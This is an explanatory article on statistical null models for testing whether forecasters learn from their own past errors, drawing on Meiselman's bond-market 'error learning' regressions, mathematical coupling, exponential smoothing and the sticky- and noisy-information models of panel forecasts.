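# Null models for testing whether forecasters update on their own past errors

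## What does it mean to update on one's own past errors?

Survey organisations, central banks and AI researchers often ask the same forecasters the same question repeatedly. Anyone who keeps the answers can compare each prediction with the outcome and with the forecaster's next prediction. These comparisons can help test whether forecasters learn from their errors.

Suppose an expert predicts that the best AI system will score 50 on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) at the end of the year. The result is 60, and her next forecast is higher. She may have noticed her mistake and adjusted. But she would also have raised her forecast if she had forgotten her first one and simply started from the latest score. She might also have raised it if the 50 was a hasty answer, lower than what she really thought, and she gave her normal answer the second time. To measure how strongly an upward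 revision suggests learning, researchers build a null model, which is an explicit model of a forecaster who does not learn from past errors, and use it to compute what the data would look like in that case.

### Errors, revisions and gain

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, here 60 − 50 = +10. When the forecast is a date, the error is the actual date minus the predicted one, so a positive error means the event came later than predicted. The forecast revision is the new forecast minus the old forecast by the same person or group. Its meaning depends on which outcome the new forecast predicts.

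Suppose the expert starts by forecasting 50 for the end of the first year and 58 for the end of the second. After seeing the first result, she raises the second forecast to 63. This is a fixed-event forecast, one she repeats for the same event or date as it comes nearer, and her revision is +5. A researcher could also follow her rolling forecast, which always looks a year ahead. It went from 50 to 63, a revision of +13, but eight of those points are growth she expected all along.

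Some real surveys fix the target date, while others fix the forecast horizon. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) uses a Merrill Lynch survey that asked around 70 fund managers each month to forecast UK inflation for one particular December, so the horizon shrank from about two years to one month. The paper contrasts this with a Gallup survey that asked each month for a forecast of inflation twelve months ahead, so the target date moved forward by a month each time.

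The gain is the fraction of the latest error that the forecaster corrects for in the next forecast. The expert missed by 10 and raised her second-year forecast by 5, so her gain is 0.5. With a gain of 1 she would have forecast 68, and with a gain of 0 she would have stayed at 58. A sluggish forecaster moves only part of the way toward what the latest evidence implies, or moves only some of the time.

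The published figure is often a consensus forecast, the mean or median of a group's forecasts. If two colleagues had said 40 and 65 when the expert said 50, the panel's median would also have been 50. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to their own news while the consensus under-reacts, so results about a panel's median do not carry over to its members, or vice versa.

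### Tracking and error correction

Tracking means revising a forecast because a new outcome gives information about the thing being forecast, while keeping the same forecasting rule. Error correction means changing the rule because one's own past errors show a pattern. Both start with a forecast error, and both can move the next forecast in the same direction.

If the expert lost every record of her earlier forecasts but kept the full list of benchmark scores, she could carry on as before if she was tracking, because her rule needs only the scores. If she was correcting errors, she could not continue, because she would no longer know what her errors were.

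The field's vocabulary makes this distinction easy to miss. In *Models of Adaptive Forecasting*, Mincer (1969) uses "error learning" to describe how people form expectations when they revise them in proportion to the latest surprise. He shows that this rule is the same as exponential extrapolation, a weighted average of past values in which the weights shrink by a constant ratio going back in time. A forecaster who only averages old scores, giving the most weight to recent ones, therefore fits the description of an error learner exactly. Errors and revisions are also proportional in the linear model in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), a study of sales forecasts, although forecasters in such a model do not consult their track records.

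The two kinds of forecaster behave differently when the same error recurs. Suppose benchmark scores rise by 13 points a year, to 60, 73 and 86, while the expert assumes growth of 8 points and keeps her gain of 0.5. Her one-year-ahead forecasts are then 50, 63 and 76. She revises upward each year, in the direction of her last miss, but her forecasts remain 10 points too low.

An expert who reviewed her own file would see errors of +10, +10 and +10, and could respond in several ways. The simplest is to remove the persistent bias by adding 10 to whatever her usual method produces. She might instead decide that her assumed growth rate is wrong and raise it from 8 points a year to 13, which lifts her forecasts by 5 points one year out but by 25 points five years out. She might conclude that she reacts too slowly, and raise her gain from 0.5 to 0.9 after repeated misses on the same side. Or she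 might leave her central forecast alone and widen the interval around it, for example from 70–82 to 60–92.

Tracking is not always easy to distinguish from error correction. If the expert's rule always included re-estimating growth from the last few scores, a new growth rate is just tracking under a more elaborate rule. The new rate counts as error correction only if the run of misses made her change it.

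Wider intervals raise the same difficulty. Under Bayesian learning (the revision of beliefs by the rules of probability), forecasters should grow more certain as the target date approaches. Manzan studied the probability ranges that professional forecasters attach to their predictions and found that forecasters often do not grow more certain, particularly when a data release is extreme relative to what they had expected. Widening the range is a sensible reaction to a bad miss, but it does not by itself show whether forecasters doubt their own method or are only responding to an unusual piece of news.

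### The usual test, and three ways to pass it

The standard way to look for learning is a regression of the revision on the previous error. A researcher collects many rounds of forecasts and fits the line

revision = *a* + *b* × previous error + residual

where the slope *b* measures how far forecasts move, on average, for each point of error. A clearly positive *b* means that forecasters tend to revise in the direction of the miss.

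Positive slopes are common. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) applies a test of this type to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters, and reports that they "adaptively update" on all 21 economic outcomes, even after a strict adjustment for running 21 tests. Psychologists have given the slope a more suggestive name, the "learning rate". *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism* uses this name for the slope of people's updates on their estimation errors in an experiment where they estimated how likely a friend or a stranger was to suffer a misfortune, learned the average likelihood, and estimated again.

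The slope also depends on whether the researcher uses revisions with a moving target or a fixed one. Mincer fitted both versions to forecasts of US gross national product from 1952 to 1964. For one set of forecasts made twelve months ahead, the slope was −0.23 with a moving target and +0.29 with a fixed one, neither of them large compared with its standard error. At six months the two slopes were 0.27 and 0.57. Both versions used the same forecasts over the same years, which is a reason to be wary of any "learning" slope reported without saying what was held fixed.

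Even when a researcher has chosen the revision carefully and the slope is clearly positive, at least three different things could have produced the slope.

One source of spurious correlation is mathematical coupling, which arises when two computed quantities share a term. The revision is the new forecast minus the old forecast, and the error is the outcome minus the old forecast. When the old forecast is unusually low, both differences tend to be high, regardless of the forecaster's reasoning. In the extreme case where the old forecast, the new forecast and the outcome are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the slope of the revision on the error averages 0.5. Mincer warned in a footnote about a closely related problem, that an overlapping term in one popular measure could produce an apparent pattern "even when forecasting is random".

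Medical researchers have met the trap many times, because they like to ask whether patients who start out worse improve more. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects...*, drew two unrelated sets of 50 random numbers and treated them as performance before and after brain stimulation. The correlation between the first set and the change was −0.67. (It is negative because the starting value enters one side with a plus and the other with a minus. In the forecasting regression the old forecast enters both sides with a minus, so the false correlation is positive.)

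Noisy answers cause a similar distortion when the quantities are not pure noise. Lega and colleagues calculate that if 40 percent of the variance in the first measurement is error, a true correlation of 0.01 will appear as about −0.39. The expert's hasty 50 in the opening example is a noisy answer. If someone had asked her again the next morning, before any result was out, she might have said 55.

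The second explanation is tracking. The benchmark result of 60 is informative about next year's score, so a competent forecaster should revise her forecast when she sees it. The third is error correction, the only one of the three that deserves to be called learning from one's own errors. The regression detects it rather poorly. An expert who only widens her interval has a revision of zero. If an expert raises her gain after several misses, her slope increases over time, but a single slope fitted to all the years will obscure the increase.

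*Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* tests whether professional forecasters revise their forecasts in the direction of their errors, and also tests a theory of when they should speed up their learning. The forecasters who passed the first test on every outcome did much less well on the second, which comes closer to testing error correction. They generally did not fit the theory, and for 10 of the 21 outcomes there was evidence of the opposite behaviour, such as learning faster after smaller errors.

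All three sources can operate at once. *An Unobserved Component Modeling Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts* (Tian and Goodwin, 2018) treats each revision as a mixture of new information, the removal of noise unrelated to the target, and the correction of systematic bias. Tian and Goodwin applied the method to forecasts of Melbourne's daily maximum temperature issued up to 14 days ahead, and found that new information was the dominant source of revisions within the last seven days. Their bias term is close to error correction but not the same, because it can differ between, say, the ten-day and three-day forecasts but cannot change over time. They acknowledge that a learning forecaster's bias might change, but they hold it constant so that the model can be estimated. The model therefore would not detect that a forecasting office had slowly learned from its mistakes.

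### Why zero is the wrong baseline

A conventional significance test measures how surprising the estimated slope would be if the true slope were zero. In this regression, a true slope of zero means that the forecaster gives perfectly steady answers and does not react to results. Hardly anyone forecasts like that, and nobody should. Rejecting zero therefore rules out an implausible forecaster, but not the sluggish forecaster or the noisy one.

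Using the wrong null value can reverse a finding. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, re-examines data on 47 dental lesions before and after surgery. Initial pocket depth and percentage improvement had a correlation of 0.354, which is significantly above zero and seems to show that deeper pockets improved more. But the two quantities share a term, and Tu calculates that their correlation would have been 0.63 with no real relationship. The observed correlation is significantly below that value, which leads to the conclusion that deeper pockets improved proportionally less. Similarly, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, on recovery after stroke, gives −0.71 as the appropriate null value for the correlation between starting level and change when the two measurements are unrelated.

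Zero is a valid baseline for some other tests of forecasts. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested whether forecasters use all the information they have. If they do, their revisions should not be predictable from their own earlier revisions, which they already knew about. The correlation between the two should therefore be zero, but it was positive in fifty of fifty-one tests. By contrast, the benchmark result of 60 arrived after the old forecast and before the new one, so an efficient forecaster would respond to it as new information.

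So the null model has to describe a forecaster who responds to news, perhaps slowly and with some noise, but never looks at her own record. In the running example, the simulated expert adds 8 points for growth each January, plus half of the latest miss and a little random scatter. If the scatter is small, the simulated data give a slope of around 0.5, even though the expert is not learning from her record. An estimate of 0.5 from a real expert is therefore no evidence of learning, even if it is statistically significant. A steeper slope would not be enough by itself either, since it could come from a tracker with a higher gain.

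The choice of baseline can affect how large a bias appears. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, participants revised their estimates by an average of 1.08 more after good news than after bad news, a modest optimism bias against a baseline of no difference. The researchers also simulated Bayesian updaters, which revised their estimates by 0.93 more after bad news than after good news. Measured against that model, the participants' bias was about twice as large.

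### Trusting a panel that has been wrong

Suppose a planner knows that a panel's forecasts were 10 points too low in each of the last two years, and she must decide whether to add 10 to this year's forecast. If the panel is tracking like the expert above, and scores keep rising at the same pace, she should add 10, because the new forecast will again be 10 too low. If the panel has already found and removed its bias, adding 10 corrects for it twice and leaves her 10 too high. The panel revised upward after its misses in both cases, so she can't tell from the revision which case she is in.

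She should also be modest about her ability to fix the forecasts, because three misses in a row on the same side can easily be bad luck. Croushore (2025), writing on forecasts of US output, cites work finding that research on patterns in forecast errors is not very robust and that forecasters could not have used it to do better in real time.

People are most tempted to read revisions as a sign of quality when there is no track record to check, as with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most valuable work). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mainly drafted under human direction, points out that nobody can score AGI forecasts because AGI has not arrived. Some prominent forecasters moved their dates later in late 2025, and the report called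 the changes "healthy signs of a forecasting community that updates on evidence". These forecasters may have been tracking new evidence, which is better than stubbornly keeping the old dates. But a later date does not show that they changed how they forecast, and a planner needs evidence of such a change to know whether they will be less wrong next time.

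## Why do revisions follow errors when nobody consults the errors?

A forecaster who uses an ordinary method of averaging past results will revise in the direction of every error. Economists worked this out in the 1960s while debating how bond investors form expectations.

### Averaging old results

Suppose an analyst forecasts next year's benchmark score by mixing the latest result with what she had expected it to be. She gives the result a weight of *a* and her old forecast the remaining weight:

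new forecast = *a* × outcome + (1 − *a*) × old forecast

Statisticians call this exponential smoothing. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that contain *a* gives

new forecast = old forecast + *a* × (outcome − old forecast)

The bracket now contains the forecast error, so the same rule can be described as adding a fraction *a* of the latest error to the old forecast. With *a* = 0.3, an old forecast of 50 and an outcome of 60, the first version gives 18 + 35 = 53 and the second gives 50 + 3 = 53. The revision is 3 and the error is 10, so the gain is 0.3. A researcher who regressed this analyst's revisions on her errors would find a slope of exactly 0.3 and a perfect fit.

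Both versions include the old forecast, but the analyst does not have to remember it. Substituting each forecast into the next leaves a weighted average of the scores alone, with a weight of 0.3 on the latest, 0.21 on the one before and 0.147 on the one before that. Mincer equated this weighted average with error learning.

The identity also works in the other direction. A colleague might record her latest error every January and correct for 30 percent of it. Her forecasts would be identical to the analyst's, so nobody could tell from the numbers which of them had consulted past errors. Even the colleague is only tracking, since ten errors in a row in the same direction would not change how she responds to the eleventh.

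Smoothing can also be the best method available. Mincer cites the economist John Muth's result that, for one kind of series, no other linear forecast has a smaller average squared error. In such a series, a fixed fraction of every surprise is permanent. If the fraction is 0.3, a surprise of 10 points raises this year's score by 10 and each later score by 3, so the best response is to raise the forecast by 3. The ideal gain therefore depends on how much of each surprise lasts, not on how willing the forecaster is to learn. A gain of 0.3 would be too low if surprises lasted in full, and too high if they vanished by the following year.

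### Meiselman and the bond market

A test that the economist David Meiselman published in 1962 popularized the phrase "error learning." He had no survey of investors, so he inferred their forecasts from bond yields. If a one-year bond yields 2 percent and a two-year bond yields 3 percent a year, a buyer of the two-year bond in effect earns 4 percent in the second year. Economists call the 4 percent a forward rate. According to the expectations hypothesis, it is also the market's forecast of the one-year bond yield a year from now.

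Earlier researchers had mostly tested this hypothesis by checking whether the implied forecasts came true, which they often didn't. Meiselman reasoned that forward rates could reflect forecasts even if those forecasts were wrong. Diller (1969) explains in *Expectations in the Term Structure of Interest Rates* that Meiselman looked for a trait that known forecasts share and then checked whether forward rates had it. The trait he chose was that forecasters revise their forecasts for later dates when they have just been wrong.

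Kessel (1965) gives a worked example in *Explanations of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*. At the start, bonds of one, two, three and four years yield 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent. Those yields imply that one-year bonds will yield 3 percent next year, 5 percent the year after and 7 percent the year after that. A year later, bonds of one, two and three years yield 2, 3.3 and 4 percent. The market had forecast a one-year yield of 3 percent, so the error is −1. The new yields imply one-year yields of 4.6 and 5.4 percent for the following two years, down from 5 and 7. These revisions, −0.4 and −1.6, are in the same direction as the error.

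Meiselman did this calculation for every year from the start of the twentieth century to 1954, using David Durand's yield curves for high-grade corporate bonds. A yield curve plots the yields of otherwise similar bonds against the years left until they mature. Durand fitted his curves through each year's scatter of individual bonds. Meiselman then regressed the revision on the latest error separately for each horizon from one to eight years. The table gives his results, with the slopes as Diller recomputed them. Its last column comes from a formula of Mincer's.

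| Years ahead | Slope on the latest error | Share of variation explained | Share that Mincer's formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

When the one-year rate was one percentage point above its forward rate, the forward rate for the following year rose by 0.70 points on average, and the one for eight years ahead rose by 0.21. All eight slopes were clearly above zero. The constants were close to zero, as Meiselman's hypothesis required, since there should have been no revision without an error.

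Kessel called the results "striking evidence" that the expectations hypothesis was valid. Sargent (1971) wrote in *Expectations at the Short End of the Yield Curve* that the profession had largely followed Meiselman's lead and abandoned the search for accurate forecasts.

The same equation fitted some other data much better than the rest. *The Term Structure of Interest Rates* (Conard 1966) reports regressions that Conard's student Jonathan Freudenthal ran on US government securities from 1951 to 1963. The slopes were between 0.77 and 0.79 and the correlations between 0.98 and 0.99, even higher than Meiselman's, although the constants were no longer zero. Kessel ran five tests on short-term Treasury bills and found correlations from 0.21 to 0.85, only one above 0.36. *The Term Structure of Interest Rates, the Expectations Hypothesis* (Bonello 1968) reviews a study by J. A. G. Grant, who criticised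 the Durand data and applied the model to quarterly British yields from 1924 to 1962, where it explained little. If the slope measured how well investors learn, these results would mean that British investors were poor learners, and that American investors learned much better about bonds than about bills.

Meiselman asked whether forward rates are forecasts. His argument did not require investors to study their own mistakes, and his regression gave no evidence that they did.

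### Any extrapolation passes the test

Exponential smoothing is only one way of averaging the past, and it does not fit Meiselman's table. A forecaster who uses exponential smoothing without a trend expects the same value at every future date, so she revises all her forecasts by the same amount and the slope should be equal at every horizon. Meiselman's slopes fell from 0.70 to 0.21 as the horizon lengthened. Mincer showed that this pattern still does not imply that the market consults its errors, because a much wider class of rules leads to the same kind of equation.

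Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's value as a weighted sum of past values, with any fixed weights. To forecast two years ahead, she applies the same weights again, using her forecast for next year in place of the value she does not yet have. When that value arrives, she substitutes it for the forecast and recalculates. Nothing else in the sum has changed, so her revision must equal the weight on the latest value times her forecast error, which is the actual value minus the forecast.

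Suppose the last two benchmark scores were 40 and 50, and her rule weights the latest score by 0.7 and the one before it by 0.3.

- Her forecast for next year is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47.
- Her forecast for the year after is 0.7 × 47 + 0.3 × 50 = 47.9.
- Next year's score turns out to be 60, so her error is +13.
- Her new forecast for the year after is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57.

The revision is 57 − 47.9 = 9.1, which is 0.7 times the error, though she never worked out the error. At longer horizons the slope combines several weights. For a forecast two years ahead, it is the first weight squared plus the second weight, here 0.49 + 0.3 = 0.79.

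Because the relation is exact, a researcher can also recover the weights from the slopes. Diller did this with Meiselman's figures. The one-year slope of 0.70 is the weight on the latest interest rate. Squaring it gives 0.49, and the two-year slope is 0.53, so the weight on the previous year's rate is only about 0.03. The remaining weights are also small, and after Diller smoothed the weights, the first was about nine times the sum of all the others. On this reading, the bond market's forecasts depended mostly on the current rate and only slightly on older ones. Diller noticed that the smoothed weights fell very slowly after the first, which suggested that rates from more than ten years back still had a small effect.

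Mincer's formula also accounts for the declining fit. A forecast for a distant year depends on the forecasts for all the years before it, and each of those contains some judgment or noise unrelated to past rates. This noise accumulates with distance, so the latest error explains less and less of the revision. Given only the slopes and the fit at one year, the formula predicts the other seven values to within about 0.08, as the table shows. Diller argued that a single extrapolation rule, applied at every horizon, would produce the same decline. He was replying to some economists who had taken the weaker fit at long horizons to mean that investors had no firm expectations about the distant future.

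A market that learned from its errors should forecast at least as well as a formula based on past rates. Diller found that forward rates were slightly less accurate than the best linear extrapolation of past rates. He acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair, since forward rates may include a risk premium as well as a forecast.

### Forecasts made from random numbers

If a mechanical rule can imitate learning, how little information does it need? Buse (1967) brought random numbers into the argument over Meiselman's test in *Interest rates, the Meiselman model and random numbers*. A simple construction, not taken from Buse, explains why random numbers pose such a problem for the learning explanation.

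Suppose each year's one-year interest rate is drawn at random around a normal level of 4 percent, roughly the level that Diller's regressions imply. A fixed formula then sets the forward rates, so that each lies 70 percent as far from 4 as the rate for the year before. If this year's draw is 6 percent, the forward rates are 5.4 percent for next year and 4.98 percent for the year after. If next year's draw is 3 percent, the error is 3 − 5.4 = −2.4. The forward rate for the year after falls from 4.98 to 3.3 percent, so the revision is −1.68, which is exactly 0.7 times the error.

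Revisions are proportional to errors whatever numbers are drawn. If the old draw differs from 4 percent by *x* and the new draw by *y*, the error is *y* − 0.7*x*. The revision of the forecast for the following year is 0.7*y* − 0.49*x*, which is 0.7 times the error. For a forecast *n* years ahead, the slope of the revision on the error is 0.7 to the power *n*. The slopes start at 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34 and fall to 0.06 at eight years, with a perfect correlation and a constant of zero throughout. Meiselman's slopes started at 0.70, 0.53 and 0.40 and fell more slowly.

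So these artificial rates pass Meiselman's test more convincingly than the real ones did, but they are poor forecasts. Every draw is independent of the last, so the best prediction is always 4 percent, and a market that had learned anything from its record would have stopped changing its forecasts. The regression picks up only the smooth formula that connects each year's forward rates to that year's draw.

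Actual interest rates are not random draws, and forward rates may well contain genuine forecasts. The construction shows only that the correlation is not evidence that they do. It is also a reason to be wary of data smoothed before the analysis, such as Durand's fitted curves.

Bonello had a related difficulty when he compared five theories of how investors form expectations, using US government securities from 1953 to 1967. One theory was error learning. In the others, investors expect rates to return to normal, the recent trend to continue, or past cycles to repeat. For four of the five maturities, at least two theories passed all his tests, so he could not single out a correct one. Four of the theories fitted well largely because they shared one explanatory variable, which did about as well by itself.

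### The shared old forecast

The bond-market construction depends on a formula that ties the forecasts together. Mathematical coupling does not require such a formula, and a short proof shows that it gives a slope of 0.5 even for three unrelated numbers.

Let *F* be the old forecast, *G* the new forecast and *Y* the outcome. Suppose all three are independent of one another and have the same variance, *v*. The revision is *G* − *F* and the error is *Y* − *F*. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they move together, and here it expands to

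cov(*G* − *F*, *Y* − *F*) = cov(*G*, *Y*) − cov(*G*, *F*) − cov(*F*, *Y*) + var(*F*)

The first three terms are zero because the numbers are independent. The last term is *v*, which comes from the shared old forecast. The revision and the error each have a variance of 2*v*, since each is a difference between two independent numbers. The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the error, *v* / (2*v*) = 0.5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which is also 0.5.

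People who forecast for a living do better than random numbers, but their answers still contain some scatter. Suppose a forecaster has a settled view of next year's score. Her first answer is that view plus some random scatter with variance *s*². The outcome differs from her view by a surprise with variance *v*. Her second answer is her settled view, plus a fraction *k* of the surprise, plus fresh scatter. The same algebra then gives

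slope = (*s*² + *kv*) / (*s*² + *v*)

This is a weighted average of 1 and *k*. She appears to correct the part of her error that came from scatter in full, only because the scatter does not repeat, and she responds to the part that came from a real surprise with her true gain *k*.

If a forecaster's scatter has a standard deviation of 5 points and the surprises have a standard deviation of 10, her slope is 25 / 125 = 0.2 even if she ignores results completely (*k* = 0). If she passes on 30 percent of each surprise, her slope is 55 / 125 = 0.44, so a researcher who took the slope as her gain would overstate it by almost half. The distortion is largest for quantities that are easy to predict. If the surprises have a standard deviation of only 2 points, a forecaster who ignores every result has a slope of 25 / 29, or 0.86. Nearly all of her error is her own scatter, so nearly all of it disappears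 when she answers again.

The formula assumes that the scatter is independent from one forecast to the next. A permanent bias has the opposite effect. If some members of a panel are always too optimistic and others always too pessimistic, each member's bias cancels out of the revisions but remains in the errors, which lowers the slope for the pooled members. Taking the median of a large panel removes much of the independent scatter, though a group's average can lag for other reasons. Researchers can also estimate the coupling in a real data set by shuffling the outcomes among the forecasts, as part of fitting a null model.

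A shared term can even push the slope down. In Meiselman's data the error and the revision concern different years, so no single forecast enters both, but the two old forecasts come from the same yield curve. In Kessel's example, suppose someone had misread the original two-year yield as 2.1 percent instead of 2.0. The forward rate for the next year would rise from 3 to 3.2 percent, and the one for the year after would fall from 5 to 4.8. The error would then fall from −1 to −1.2 while the revision rose from −0.4 to −0.2. Misreadings of this kind would hide a positive relation. Finding out how coupling affected a particular study therefore requires working through how its variables were constructed.

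### A growth rate that nobody corrects

The expert whose forecasts stayed 10 points too low had a gain of only 0.5. Forecasts can also stay too low when the forecaster reacts fully to every result and has no scatter. Suppose a benchmark score runs 20, 35, 50, 65. The forecaster always starts from the latest score and adds 5 points for each year ahead.

| Time of forecast | Latest score | Forecast for the next year | Error when the result arrives | Forecast for year 3 |
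|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 25 | +10 | 35 |
| Year 1 | 35 | 40 | +10 | 45 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 55 | +10 | 55 |

Her one-year forecast is 10 points too low every time. After each miss she raises her forecast for year 3 by 10, from 35 to 45 to 55, and the actual score is 65. The whole of each error goes into her next forecast, so her gain is 1 and she is not sluggish in the ordinary sense. Her mistake is in the growth rate, which she still assumes to be 5 points a year at the end, although the scores rise by 15.

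These figures alone would not give a regression slope, because her errors never vary. But suppose the researcher adds a second benchmark that rises by 8 points a year, which she also assumes will rise by 5. Her errors and revisions on that benchmark are all 3 points. Pooling the two benchmarks gives a slope of exactly 1, and a researcher who read the slope as a learning rate would conclude that she learns fully from her errors.

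A forecaster who corrected the growth rate would revise differently. Suppose she changed it from 5 to 15 after the first miss. Her forecast for year 3 would jump from 35 to 65 and then stay there, because she would have no more errors to respond to, whereas a forecaster who never learns keeps revising in the same direction. In practice, scores are bumpier than this, and tripling a growth rate because of one miss would be rash. A careful forecaster would raise it in stages, and for a year or two her revisions might look much like those of someone who never raises it.

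Exponential smoothing does even worse on a rising series if the forecaster makes no separate allowance for growth. With a gain of 0.3 and scores that rise by 15 points a year, her forecasts fall further behind each year until the error reaches 50 points. At that point, 30 percent of the error is 15 points, so her yearly upward revision matches the trend and her forecasts stay 50 points too low.

The interest-rate studies include a real case of a gap that persisted alongside prompt revisions. For one-year US government securities between June 1951 and March 1963, Conard reports that forward rates were on average 0.38 percentage points higher than the rates that followed. Freudenthal's regression for the same securities and period gave a correlation of 0.98 between revisions and errors. Taken as forecasts, the forward rates were revised after nearly every miss but stayed too high on average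 for almost twelve years, which the correlation alone would not show. Kessel's explanation was that investors accept a lower yield on short-term securities because these are safer to hold, which lifts forward rates above what anyone expects. If so, the gap was not a mistake for investors to correct.

### Error patterns in machine forecasts

Economists have also drawn conclusions about psychology from patterns in forecast errors. In the most common test today, which Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced in 2015, they check whether a forecaster's revision predicts her next error, rather than whether her error predicts her next revision. If she used her information fully, the slope relating the error to the revision should be zero. A positive slope means that outcomes tend to go further in the direction of her revision, so she revised too little, which economists call underreaction.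 A negative slope means that she revised too much, or overreacted. Analysts and professional forecasters often fail the test in one direction or the other, and the usual explanation is some human weakness, such as clinging to an old belief or being carried away by striking news.

Frank, Gao and Yang (2023), in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*, applied the test to machine-learning programs that predict company earnings. The programs failed it too, and human emotion cannot explain their errors. For forecasts one year ahead, the programs' slope was near zero, while human analysts underreacted somewhat. For forecasts two years ahead, the programs overreacted strongly, while the analysts' slope was close to zero.

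Frank and colleagues propose that the explanation is regularisation, which means shrinking a model's estimated coefficients toward zero. A model fitted to limited, noisy data tends to capture chance patterns as well as real ones. Shrinking its coefficients introduces bias but makes the forecasts less erratic, and often reduces the average squared error overall.

In their mathematical model, a company's true earning power persists from year to year, and the forecaster sees it only through a noisy signal. She multiplies the latest signal by a coefficient that she has shrunk. The shrinkage makes her respond too little to real changes in earning power, which pushes the test's slope up. But she also responds to noise as though it were news, and the noise does not carry over into next year's earnings, which pushes the slope down. If earning power has a variance of 1 and keeps 90 percent of its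 value each year, and the noise has a variance of 0.5 and does not persist, their formula gives a slope of −0.37 with no shrinkage. The slope is −0.20 with a shrinkage penalty of 1 (measured on the same scale as the variances) and +0.15 with a penalty of 3. Changing only the penalty can therefore make the same forecaster appear to overreact (a negative slope) or underreact (a positive slope).

The evidence mostly agrees with this account. When Frank and colleagues increased the regularisation in their programs, the slope rose as the formula predicts. Both the analysts' and the programs' slopes were more negative for young companies and for companies that spend heavily on research, whose signals are noisier. Although the programs failed the test, their average squared error from 1986 to 2019 was 7 percent lower than the analysts'.

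One of their findings is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The researchers compared 173 analysts with technical degrees and 685 without, before and after 2013, by which time free software had made regularised forecasting easy. The technically trained analysts moved sharply toward overreaction. More shrinkage should have moved them the other way, unless the new methods also led them to rely more on noisy signals.

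It is also debatable whether the forecaster in the model is rational, because she uses only the latest signal. If she knew how the signals behaved and also weighed the older ones properly, she could filter out more of the noise, and without shrinkage her revisions would not predict her errors. So part of the overreaction comes from information she leaves unused. The case for shrinkage is stronger, because real forecasters have to estimate how the signals behave from limited data, while the model assumes they already know.

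Frank and colleagues' test examines whether revisions predict later errors, so it cannot settle whether past errors cause revisions. But it has the same weakness as Meiselman's regression. In both cases, researchers compared a slope with that of an ideal forecaster and attributed the difference to something in forecasters' minds. A mechanical procedure would have produced a similar slope, and the researchers could have learned this beforehand by running the same test on the procedure's forecasts.

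## Why can a group's average lag when its members do not?

Averaging forecasts can create a lag that no member of the panel has. Economists explain this with two standard models in which each forecaster makes the best use of incomplete information.

### Two ways for an average to fall behind

Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed the sticky-information model in 2002. In each period, a share *L* of the forecasters collects no new information and keeps its old forecasts. The others learn all the available information and make the best possible forecast. Reis later showed that updating only occasionally makes sense when collecting and processing information has a fixed cost.

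Suppose 100 panelists all predict a benchmark score of 50 for a certain date, and then news arrives that justifies a forecast of 60. If *L* is 0.6, 40 panelists see the news and move to 60, and the other 60 panelists stay at 50. The average rises to 54. In the next period, 40 percent of the remaining 60 panelists catch up, which brings the average to 56.4, and a period later it reaches 57.8. The published average keeps rising for months, although each panelist who revises moves from 50 to 60 in a single step.

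In the noisy-information model, which Michael Woodford and Christopher Sims developed, everyone updates in every period, but each forecaster sees only a private and imperfect signal. Suppose three members all expected a score of 50, the right figure is now 60, and their signals are 52, 60 and 68. Each member knows from experience that about half of any gap between her signal and her forecast is noise, so she moves halfway. Their new forecasts are 51, 55 and 59. The noise in the signals cancels out, since they average exactly 60, but the average forecast is only 55 because each member moved only halfway. Someone who could see all three signals would have trusted them more and moved further.

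### The regression that both models imply

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, the working paper behind their 2015 article, showed that both models lead to the same equation. Under sticky information, the members who do not update are a random sample of the panel, so their average equals the old average. For a fixed target date,

new average = (1 − *L*) × informed forecast + *L* × old average

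The informed forecast misses the outcome only by a surprise that nobody could have predicted. Replacing the informed forecast with the outcome minus that surprise, and rearranging, gives

outcome − new average = [*L* / (1 − *L*)] × (new average − old average) + surprise

The left side is the error of the new average, and the last bracket before the surprise is the revision. So a regression of later errors on earlier revisions should have a slope of *L* / (1 − *L*). In the panel of 100, where *L* is 0.6, the average rose by 4 and was still 6 too low. The ratio of error to revision is 6 / 4 = 1.5, which equals 0.6 / 0.4.

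Under noisy information, the gain replaces 1 − *L*, and the slope is (1 − gain) / gain. The three members had a gain of 0.5, which implies a slope of 1, and their average rose by 5, leaving an error of 5. This formula assumes that the noise cancels across members. If they all misread the same published figure, the shared noise lowers the estimated slope.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko used the average inflation forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969 to 2010, covering the current quarter and the next three. They estimated a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. Solving for *L* gives 1.23 / 2.23, or about 0.55, which means that forecasters update every six to seven months on average. Under the noisy-information model, the same slope implies a gain of about 0.45. The estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 2.21 for the slope, which corresponds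 to 0.20 to 0.69 for *L*.

The equation passed some further checks. It implies that the new and old average forecasts should predict errors only through the difference between them, which is the revision. When Coibion and Gorodnichenko entered the two averages separately, the coefficients were 1.24 and −1.27, which almost cancel. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices each predicted forecast errors when the revision was left out, but not once it was included. Unemployment still predicted errors with the revision included, which neither model explains.

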